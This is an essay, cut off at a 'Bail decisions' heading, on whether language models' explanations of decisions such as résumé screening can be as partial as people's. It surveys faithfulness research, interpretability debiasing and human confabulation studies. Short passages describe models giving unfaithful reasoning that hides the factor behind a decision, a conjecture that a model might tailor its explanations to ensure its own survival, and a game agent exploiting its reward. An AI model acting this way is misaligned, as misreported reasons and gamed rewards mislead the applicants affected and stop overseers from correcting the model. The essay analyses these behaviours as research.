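# Can AI systems explain their decisions as partially as people do?

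## Two ways to explain a decision, by reasons and by mechanism

To explain a decision is to say why the decider chose one option over the others. People mostly do this by giving reasons: what they wanted, what they believed, and what they thought favored one option. They do so without knowing what their neurons did, and often without knowing what moved them. Large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, now produce explanations of the same form. A model that screens job applications will write a sentence or two on why it rejected someone if asked.

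Philosophers, lawyers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether giving reasons for a decision is enough to explain it. One side argues that courts don't require brain scans from judges, so there is no ground for requiring the equivalent from a machine. The other side replies that wrong explanations from machines aren't acceptable just because people give wrong ones too. Both sides can be right, because an explanation can be partial in more than one way.

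### One applicant, two deciders

Suppose a company wants someone to run a warehouse team and asks for three years' experience of managing people. One applicant has worked in warehouses for six years, including one as team leader. The name on the résumé lets a reader guess the applicant's sex and ethnic background. A recruiter reads the résumé, rejects the applicant and gives the explanation "too little relevant experience". A language model given the same advertisement and résumé also outputs a rejection and, when the company asks why, outputs the same four words.

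The name matters in this example because names do affect such decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than identical résumés with African American names. Names also affect language models' decisions, though not always in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen models on 24,024 paired postings each and found that the direction of the bias reversed across model generations. So nobody can rule out that the name affected either of the two rejections, or guess from general knowledge whether it helped or hurt the applicant.

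### The explanation by reasons

The recruiter's explanation by reasons is roughly as follows. She wanted someone who could lead a shift without help, and she believed that one year as team leader does not prepare a person for that. She thought the two missing years outweighed the applicant's six years in warehouses, so she rejected the application.

People ordinarily explain intentional acts this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, in which people explain such acts by the beliefs, desires and values behind them. Sometimes they also cite the history of those reasons (the recruiter's last inexperienced hire quit after a month) or what made the act possible. People expect artificial agents to explain themselves in these terms too, according to *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition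 Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024). The recruiter's account reads almost as well with "the model" in place of "she". Whether a model literally wants or believes anything is a separate question. One can postpone it by using these words only as far as they help to predict what the model does, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

When people explain a decision by giving a reason, they are making a claim about what caused it, and they can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an act from reasons that motivate the agent. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may do so because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. A person can also have two reasons and act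 on only one of them, and Donald Davidson used this point to argue that the reasons people act on cause what they do. The two missing years may therefore be a good reason to reject the applicant without being the reason the recruiter did it, even if she offers them as her explanation.

Her account leaves out why two missing years outweighed five years of warehouse work, and whether they would have done so on another day. It also leaves out anything that influenced her without her noticing.

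### The explanation by mechanism

For the recruiter, an explanation by mechanism would start with light from the screen reaching her retina and follow the activity of her neurons through recognition and memory to the movement of her finger on the mouse. Nobody can fill in all the steps in between. People cannot sample the activations of their own neurons, as Sarkar (2022) observes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*

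A complete explanation by mechanism exists for the model's decision. A language model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of arithmetic. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. A layer of the network multiplies these numbers by others that were fixed in training, mixes in information from the rest of the text and passes new lists to the next layer. After dozens of layers, the last one produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An activation is the list of numbers at one point in this computation, such as after the twentieth layer at the last word of the résumé.

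An explanation by mechanism for the model's rejection could begin with the fact that "No" scored higher than "Yes" at the answer's position because the activations in the previous layer had certain values, which resulted from the values in the layer before that. This is true but almost useless. Sarkar argues that parameters and activations do not amount to an explanation until someone summarises them and puts them in context, just as knowing Newton's equations alone does not let anyone predict how three bodies in mutual orbit will move.

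A usable account picks out one part of the computation and shows what it does. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, give one for almost exactly the recruiting case. They fed four open models texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the two averages. Rescaled to length one, this difference is a direction *u* in the space of activations, along which the two groups lie apart. Then, while the model was judging real résumés, they moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the groups along that direction and left the rest of it alone:

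*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

One model, Mistral Small 24B, had favoured Black candidates by 11% in interview rates once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer. After the edit cancelled the direction, the gaps were typically under 1% across the models and always below 2.5%, which suggests that the direction had caused most of the gap.

This account leaves out nearly everything the applicant would want to know. It describes rates across many résumés and does not settle why the model rejected this one. It covers the influence of race and gender but not of experience. It also cannot show, by identifying a direction in activation space, whether one year as team leader is a fair reason to reject someone.

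### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A model can produce reasons at two different moments. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Because the program feeds each new token back in as input, this text can do part of the work of reaching the answer, rather as a recruiter's notes in the margin can. A self-explanation comes after the decision, like the recruiter's reply when the applicant telephones a week later, and it cannot have shaped a decision that already stood. (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use "self-explanation" for both. The narrower use is handier here, because the two can fail for different reasons.)

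A chain of thought can shape a model's answer, but in any given case it may not have. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. When the model takes the second route, the text may still be a good argument for the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes this as the difference between a valid path to the solution and the computation the model actually performed.

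Herrewijnen and colleagues are even more pessimistic about self-explanations. They argue that a model generates these explanations by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it arrived at the earlier output. They infer this from how models are built rather than measuring it, so the argument should not carry too much weight on its own.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, three leading commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9% when they had to answer with only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they reasoned first, and came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

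### Incomplete or false

"Too little relevant experience" is a partial explanation, whoever gives it. Suppose the missing two years decided the case, so that the applicant would have got an interview with three years as team leader but would still have been rejected under a different name. The explanation is then true but incomplete, since it gives the deciding factor and leaves out the commute, the typing errors and the neurons. If the name decided the case instead, and the same résumé would have gone through under another name, the explanation is false, even though it sounds just as good.

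Whether people and AI systems should be held to a common standard depends on whether "partial" means incomplete or false but plausible. If it means incomplete, the case for treating machines like people is easy to make. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that any interpretation of a model is an approximation and so loses information by definition. Requiring completeness would therefore rule out every explanation anyone has ever given. If "partial" means false but plausible, the comparison with people gives much weaker support. A company that discovers its recruiter has been rejecting applicants because of their names will not be reassured to learn that recruiters elsewhere do the same. An argument that goes from "nobody reports their neurons" to "so we may accept what the model tells us" switches from the first meaning to the second.

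In practice causes combine, so the line is harder to draw than the two simple versions suggest. Perhaps an applicant with another name would have succeeded with one year as team leader, and an applicant with this name would have succeeded with three years. Experience was then a real cause, and the explanation left out only the name. The applicant could get two more years of experience, and would be well advised to, but will never learn that there are grounds for a complaint. An omission is as harmful as a false statement when the outcome would have been different without the omitted factor and the listener had a right to know about it.

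Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a mid-2025 model from Anthropic, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11%. They examined the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped when the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of the 63 cases, and Karvonen and Marks call this unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would object to the inference, since in their view an explanation is not proved false because it omits a factor. A few sentences cannot include everything in a computation spread over a whole network.

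To tell the difference, they propose planting a hint in a question, keeping the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and having it write out its reasoning many times. If the model left out the hint only because it was compressing its reasoning, some of the attempts should mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that one small model mentioned it at least once in sixteen attempts was close to 90%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the prompt, further attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Both kinds of omission therefore seem to occur. The test is generous to the model, though, because the applicant gets only one explanation.

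### Faithful, plausible and the words around them

Researchers had often confused two qualities of an explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg urged them to distinguish the two. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who hear it, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the decision. The recruiter's four words are plausible in every version of the story, but faithful only if the decision was based on experience. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. For instance, a judge might rely on a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

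An explanation can seem good, and even be helpful, without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

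Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the decider would do in other cases. To measure it, we could give someone the recruiter's four-word explanation and twenty more résumés, and ask which applicants the recruiter would reject. Simulatability is easier to measure than faithfulness, but Zaman and Srivastava note that the two are different. If the applicants whose names put the recruiter off also have fewer years as team leaders, the observer will predict the rejections well without suspecting that the names played a part.

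Confabulation is a false explanation that the speaker believes. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, traces the term to patients with brain lesions who give fluent, confident and wrong accounts of their own behaviour, and adds that healthy people do it too. A recruiter might reject an applicant because of the applicant's name but cite experience in the rejection letter. She is lying if she knows the name influenced her and confabulating if she doesn't, though the letter is the same in both cases. Chacón Sartori attributes only a "structural analog" of confabulation to language models, which seems right because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be sincere.

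People who confabulate can be very hard to catch on a single decision. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which people justified biased choices in hiring and college admissions by inflating the value of whatever qualification their favourite had, and appeared unbiased even to themselves. As Bias Interrupters' *identifying bias in hiring guide* (2022) summarises the pattern, people tended to choose a man for his experience when he had more experience and less education than the women, and for his education when he had more education and less experience. Each explanation is plausible on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when the two are compared.

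The same holds for models, which is why researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and watching the output. All such tests are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls their validation an open problem. One change can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but consistent answers may only mean that nobody has yet found the change that would expose it, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out. Getting the same rejection after swapping the applicant's name would not rule out bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that language markers were enough to reveal ethnicity, that hobbies and activities hinted at gender, and that these clues could change who got shortlisted.

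### What people want explanations for

How much this matters depends on what the listener wants to use the explanation for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, including predicting future decisions, checking and correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and justifying a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues add contesting a decision.

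The company needs a reason that supports the rejection, but it need not be the one that moved the recruiter. A colleague could supply it afterwards from the file. An applicant who wants to contest the rejection needs to know the factor that would overturn it, so a false explanation directly harms the applicant by misdirecting the complaint.

Correcting a decider requires something one can change. In the model, this could be the direction that Karvonen and Marks found without using the model's stated reasons. One remedy for people works without examining their internal processes. In the experiments in *Constructed Criteria*, evaluators who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender no longer discriminated. Prediction requires only simulatability over the range of cases that will actually come up.

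Detecting danger is the most demanding use of an explanation. The listener wants to know whether the decider is pursuing something it would not volunteer, so an explanation that omits this is useless even if the rest is true. Sarkar raised the possibility in 2022 that a sufficiently complex model might come to favour explanations that ensure its continued survival, or learn to adapt its explanations to keep its users engaged. An employer who suspected a recruiter of a comparable hidden motive would not rely on her own account to settle the matter.

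## The argument for one standard of explanation for people and machines

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that public bodies were demanding more openness from machines than any person provides. On this view, a company that accepts "too little relevant experience" as an explanation from its recruiter may have no grounds for refusing the same explanation from its language model. The paper cites a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even though this might delay some uses of deep neural networks (networks with many layers). Nobody holds judges and loan officers to that standard, although their decisions have just as much impact.

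Zerilli and his co-authors support a legal right to an explanation, and dispute only that the explanation should describe the system's inner workings.

### Why reasons seem to be enough

The argument begins with how little people's stated reasons reveal about how they reached a decision. According to one remark quoted in support, a well-groomed loan applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one, though the refusal letter is unlikely to mention grooming. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then search the case law for support. A sentencing judge may state how much weight she gave each factor without knowing how her brain arrived at those weights. The remaining evidence comes largely from research on bias, which has found that people can hold prejudices without knowing it, that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and that recent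 events influence people's choices more than older ones. Appeals offer less protection than one might expect, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

Zerilli and colleagues then argue that such reasons still give people what they need. A couple may spend months deciding whether to buy a house, but when friends ask why, they will explain the decision in a few sentences, probably by naming the one factor out of three or four that settled it. Zerilli and colleagues think a decision on parole or on fluoridating the water supply has the same form and differs only in content. People who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect to hear only the causes that matter. The paper connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which tell a speaker to say only what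 she believes, what is necessary and what is relevant. Someone who answered the rejected applicant with a list of neurons, or of network parameters, would break the last two maxims, and the extra detail could make the decision harder to understand.

The last step in the argument is that machines can supply explanations of this kind without anyone examining their internal workings. Other software can vary the system's inputs and record how the output changes. Zerilli and colleagues take four examples about car insurance from a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues. A driver might learn that her night trips raised her predicted risk while her long experience lowered it. She might learn what share of drivers in her age group got the cheapest rate, or read about an earlier customer with similar habits who had an accident within a year. The most useful explanation, which a human underwriter could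 hardly improve on, would tell her that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night.

The argument's weak point is its step from people's opacity to the adequacy of their reasons. The couple's explanation is only incomplete, but a credit checker who disliked an applicant's unshaven face and cites the applicant's income has given a false one. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation need not be true, but they rely on examples like the couple's to argue that human reasons are adequate.

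### Dennett's three stances

The comparison between people and machines rests on Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. To predict a chess program's next move from the physical stance, one would describe the voltages in the computer's chips and calculate from the laws of physics what they will do next. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation before the game ended. From the design stance, one uses the knowledge that the program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach and plays the move that leads to the best score. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules. An opponent who has never seen a line of code can then predict that the program will probably move its queen if the queen is under attack and can escape.

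Explanation by reasons belongs to the intentional stance, and explanation by mechanism belongs to the other two stances. Dennett does not require the chess program to have a mind like a person's, but he allows us to attribute a belief to a system only if doing so is part of the most successful way of predicting its behaviour. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh emphasise this condition in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), their reply to Zerilli and colleagues. If attributing beliefs adds nothing to the predictions, there is no explanation from the intentional stance.

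Zerilli and colleagues treat beliefs and desires as useful summaries of neural processes that are too complicated to describe, and leave open whether they are real in any deeper sense. They think the intentional stance extends to any system whose internal states represent things and change according to formal rules, which they believe includes neural networks. People justify decisions to one another in terms of beliefs and desires, and Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's decisions should be justified in the same terms rather than by an account of its inner workings.

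Their car insurance examples fit this conclusion only loosely, since "night trips raised the predicted risk" does not mention anything the software believes or wants. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) adds that many writers deny that current algorithms have an intentional level, and it defines transparency by causes instead. A factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, while holding the other causes fixed, would change the outcome or its probability. A system is transparent to someone to the extent that she is in a position to grasp such explanations. For example, "Candidate B lacks the relevant work experience" counts as an explanation if more experience would have improved B's chances. This standard is stricter, but it still applies to both hiring committees and programs. If a recruiter rejected B because of his name and gave other reasons, those reasons would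 fail the standard however natural they sounded.

### The argument in two premises

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, condenses the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues as follows:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then people who worry that opaque AI should be more transparent are mistaken.
3. So people who worry that opaque AI should be more transparent are mistaken.

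The first premise rests on the claims that people's stated reasons often do not match the process that produced the decision, and that developers can make a machine transparent in every way that a person is. The second rests on the claim that we are content to let people decide with limited transparency, so the same amount should be good enough for machines. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. Hill rejects the second because he thinks a machine's hidden processes may be more dangerous than a person's.

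Whether machines are as transparent as people is largely a question of fact. The next four sections cover the evidence, first on people and then on language models. The section after those discusses whether equal transparency would be enough.

Zerilli and colleagues had already answered some objections to treating people and machines alike. They would base the standard on what is at stake in a decision, regardless of who makes it. A parole decision calls for continual monitoring, while a certificate of competence may be enough for a program that ranks web pages. One algorithm may affect millions of people, as a supreme court does, and in both cases the scale only shows that the stakes are high. They would even accept a double standard if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little reason to use machines that were no better.

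Their answer to the objection that nobody can dismiss, fine or imprison an algorithm is hard to accept. They reply that people need such penalties because they have bad incentives, and that machines have none. But developers train many systems by rewarding them, and a system can collect the reward in a way that nobody intended. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes a network at OpenAI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It steered the boat in endless circles away from the course and never finished the race, because picking up bonus items there kept raising its score.

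### From brains to networks

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suggest a stronger view than Zerilli and colleagues do. People successfully explained one another's actions long before anyone knew that neurons existed, and most still do so without knowing anything about the brain. Finding out someone's reasons therefore doesn't require knowledge of the brain. Cappelen and Dever are tempted to infer that such knowledge is also irrelevant, in which case studying the inside of a network could not reveal its reasons either.

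They are right to put this step cautiously. One can tell the time without opening a clock, but to find out why it loses ten minutes a day, one has to open it. Günther and Kasirzadeh give the human example of people with a neurological disorder that makes them involuntarily shout obscenities at others. An observer could attribute to them a desire to insult strangers, and this would predict the outbursts, though no better than the diagnosis does. They have no such desire, and knowing about the disorder corrects the observer's mistake about their reasons. Similarly, Karvonen and Marks traced an influence of race on hiring decisions by comparing activations, without consulting any stated reason.

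Buckner defends a version of the argument for deep networks in general, and deliberately leaves language aside. He thinks critics compare networks with an inflated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Some critics consider image classifiers uninterpretable because the pictures researchers generate to activate a single unit as strongly as possible include strange hybrids, such as a "pig-snail" and a "camel-bird". But odd internal features do not distinguish networks from brains. When other researchers used the same technique on neurons in a live monkey, they got pictures just as strange, and people cannot call to mind the image that would most excite one of their own neurons.

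Buckner also separates what caused a decision from what would justify it. He cites experiments that suggest people cannot report both by looking inward, as common sense assumes they can. In one of his examples about machines, researchers collected the justifications people gave while playing the video game *Frogger* and trained a program to attach similar ones to a network's moves. Human judges preferred these justifications to a plain announcement of the next move and to the network's own confidence values, which were probably the most accurate account of what caused the move. The researchers conceded that the factors in the justifications had no direct causal link to the moves.

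This example supports the claim that machines can supply the same sort of reasons as people, but it also shows that the claim guarantees little. Buckner concludes that networks have no basic interpretability problem that human minds lack, though he allows there may be good reasons to demand more from networks. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends his charge of bias to how researchers assess language models, while *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the premise that people and AI systems are equally opaque.

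### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for a double standard. They start from a premise they think Zerilli and colleagues accept, that a decision should be as transparent as can reasonably be achieved. If machines can reasonably be made more transparent than people, that is already a reason to ask for more transparency from machines.

Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's angle in flight relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, so the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the explanation is that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. This is a fair description, but it hides what an engineer most needs to know, that a single faulty sensor was enough to produce the belief.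 The designers could have prevented the disaster by making the system robust to one bad reading, but nobody would discover this from the belief alone, because many different designs could have produced it.

A defender of Zerilli and colleagues could try to extend the explanation by reasons, saying that the system believed the nose was too high because its sensor indicated this and it had no second source to check. This explanation names the fault, but someone has to look at the design before giving it, since the system would have held the same belief if three sensors had agreed.

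Günther and Kasirzadeh then argue that algorithms should face a higher standard by default because people are responsible for how they are designed. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design, whereas nobody can easily rewire a brain. They allow exceptions, for example when strict requirements would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough. They also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection and that machines have no such right.

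How much of this applies to language models depends on what "design" means. An engineer could learn from the plans of the aircraft's system that it relied on one sensor. The developers of a language model choose its architecture and training text, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so they cannot learn from the architecture why the model rejected an applicant. Günther and Kasirzadeh are therefore too favourable to language models when they contrast algorithms whose principles are well understood with brains whose principles are not.

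The argument from responsibility still holds despite this difference. Developers can read and alter any activation in a model, which no neurologist can do with a recruiter's brain, and they decide whether to release the model. So they can't refuse to look inside it on the ground that nobody looks inside people. How much they would find is a separate question. The applicant would gain less from an account of the model's design than from a true explanation that gives the reasons for the decision.

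### A feature that matches no concept

Zerilli and colleagues assume that an explanation by reasons is available for any working system. Günther and Kasirzadeh deny this too. They imagine a neural network that decides whether a picture contains a dog. The input consists of 1,200 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, each of which represents the colour of one pixel. The layers of the network combine these into further features, and one of the decisive ones might be

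*f* = *x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅

The network may classify pictures accurately, but *f* does not correspond to an ear, a tail or anything else people have a word for. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper black box", because nobody can find out its reasons or even put them into words.

They then try the car insurance explanations on the network. One explanation is that *f* strongly influenced the answer, but this does not attribute any belief to the network, since nobody knows what *f* is about. Another is that the network would have found a dog if pixel 2 had been blue. This may be true of one picture but not the next. Suppose that *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₄ and *x*₅ all equal 1 in the first picture, so that *f* is 1. Halving *x*₂ raises *f* to 8, which might be enough to change the decision. If *x*₄ is 0 in the second picture, *f* stays at 0 after the same change. Someone who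 attributed to the network the belief that pixel 2 matters would therefore often predict its answers wrongly, so the attribution fails Dennett's condition.

Günther and Kasirzadeh object to settling for approximate explanations, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. They argue that nobody can check whether an approximation captures the network's real reasons if nobody knows what the original feature means. They conclude that, until better methods exist, we can explain proper black boxes only from the design stance, and that this requires a double standard. They accept the argument of Zerilli and colleagues for logic-based chess computers and some other transparent systems, whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs and intentions to them.

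The example proves less than Günther and Kasirzadeh want it to. Dennett's condition concerns the behaviour of a whole system, and a single feature without a name does not make that behaviour unpredictable. If it did, the experiment on monkey neurons would suggest that monkeys are proper black boxes as well. Behaviour that no sensible belief could predict would be a better reason to withhold the intentional stance. Image classifiers sometimes behave like this. Buckner reproduces a case in which a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change too small for people to notice, labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The remedy that Günther and Kasirzadeh propose is also disappointing, because an explanation from the design stance would have to cite *f* itself, an exact formula from which the dog's owner would learn nothing.

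Language models avoid part of this problem because their inputs are words. One can change a meaningful detail, such as the applicant's years as team leader, and see whether the model still rejects the applicant. The intentional stance also predicts a good deal of what these models do. Someone who assumes that a model knows French and wants to be helpful will correctly expect it to translate a letter on request. It would therefore be wrong to claim that reasons can never explain what language models do.

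But a language model can state a reason whether or not anything inside it corresponds to that reason. The dog classifier outputs only a label, which nobody mistakes for an explanation. A language model could output "too little relevant experience" even if the feature that decided the case were as shapeless as *f*. Dennett's condition can be used to test that sentence. We may attribute to the model the belief that experience matters only if doing so helps us predict its decisions about other applicants. If the model rejects applicants with five years as team leader as often as those with one, it does not have that belief, even if its rejection letters cite experience. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* later made help with prediction part of its own standard.

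## Experiments on how well people explain their own choices

The claim that machines are at least as transparent as people depends on how often people's stated reasons match what caused their choices. This is hard to check in ordinary life. When a recruiter says she chose a candidate for his experience, nobody else can observe whether that was her reason. Psychologists therefore run experiments in which they change one detail of a situation for some participants, measure how much the choices change, and then ask the participants what influenced them.

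### Four identical pairs of stockings

The most famous result of this kind came by accident, in a supposed consumer survey described in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). The experimenters asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. They had tried to influence people with smell, which didn't work, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

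In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named things such as a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

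Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by judging which causes would plausibly lead to them, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they decided. In an experiment that supports this, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* either with or without a graphic description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so those who had read it apparently knew no more about its influence than the others could guess.

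If this theory is correct, people explain their choices accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds plausible, and inaccurately otherwise. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will often be right, because that is an obvious reason to reject someone. But she would give the same explanation just as readily if the real cause had been the applicant's name.

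### Objections to the early experiments

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that researchers cannot infer an individual's ignorance from a difference between groups. In the detergent experiment, for example, about twenty of every hundred students who had learned a cue gave the expected answer, and about ten of those would have given it anyway. A student who explained his answer by saying that his mother used Tide may have been one of those ten, so his explanation could be true. He also could not easily discover the cue's effect, because he had taken part in only one version of the experiment and could not compare it with the other.

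Smith and Miller also criticised the statistics in several of the studies. When they reanalysed one study by Nisbett and another colleague, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to how they had made their judgments. They advised researchers to ask when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded part of this. The planted cause may have been necessary but not sufficient for a choice, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. A student may name Tide because a cue about the sea reminded him of the box in his mother's kitchen. If he mentions only the box, his explanation is incomplete, but the box is still a real cause.

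The stocking study is harder to explain away, because all four pairs were the same and nobody can have chosen one for its superior quality. But the position of the last pair may have made it look or feel better. A shopper who said it seemed softer would then be reporting her reason correctly without knowing why it seemed softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on this study have not identified what introspection is supposed to reveal. This seems fair for the reasons shoppers gave, but not for their denials that position had any influence, which were false for at least some of them.

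Some shoppers may have denied it only to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises the broader concern that participants were responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect, and calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. Nisbett and Wilson also deliberately looked for cases in which people would be wrong about their reasons, although most of their own predictions about what would influence people were wrong too.

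Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the reliability of a report depends on what the speaker has to do to produce it. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only needs to put into words what she is attending to, and Ericsson and Simon considered such reports good evidence. Someone who explains a finished decision must first remember what she attended to. If the cause was never among those things, she can only infer an answer. The shoppers had no reason to attend to position while they compared the stockings, so they were bound to answer poorly when asked about it a minute later. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their studies do not rule out accurate reports by people who are coached in introspection or who stop to examine their thinking halfway through.

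### Defending a choice one did not make

To show that a particular person's explanation of a choice is false, an experimenter has to know what she chose and get her to explain something else. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter hid a second card behind each photograph. After the participant chose, he laid the photographs face down and slid her a hidden card showing the face she had rejected. She picked it up and explained why she had chosen it.

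Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Even counting those where participants said only in later interviews that something had seemed odd, the total was no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

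Three raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants were certainly confabulating, because they praised features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair after they had chosen a blonde. Others described the woman they had actually preferred, for instance mentioning her smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Of the people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

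The experiment shows that people can sincerely give false reasons for a choice, but not how many of their other reasons were false. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful explanation is what needs proof, but the experiment can't establish this. A participant who believes that she picked the dark-haired woman will naturally look for something attractive about dark hair, and she holds that belief because the experimenter deceived her. Recruiters are rarely deceived about which candidate they chose. True and false explanations are still similar in ordinary life, so an applicant can learn very little about whether a recruiter's explanation is true from how confident or detailed it is.

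### Keeping to the swapped choice

Other experimenters have found choice blindness in people's tastes, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who accept a false account of their own opinion go on to hold it. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed, from 0 to 100%, with twelve policy statements, such as a proposal to put the Swedish state back in charge of elementary schools. The tablet then showed them four of their answers again, but with two moved across the middle of the scale, so that an opponent of a policy appeared to support it. All participants had to read out their positions, and half also had to explain them.

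Participants could press a button to change an answer, but they corrected only about half of the altered ones. Both groups' opinions had shifted when they rated the same policies again later in the session, and the shift remained a week later. It was much larger among those who had argued for the altered position. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed this. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

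The change in preference does not always last. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier study with faces, in which false feedback altered people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also confidently rejected the outcome they had intended if they had reached it through an incorrect movement, and that this too changed their later preferences.

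People held a position more strongly after arguing for it, which fits the idea of mindshaping, that stating a reason commits the speaker to act in line with it afterwards. These experiments did not test hiring, but if the same happens there, a recruiter who falsely cites experience today may give experience more weight next month. Her explanation would then help predict her future decisions, even though it was wrong about the decision it was meant to explain.

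### Bail decisions

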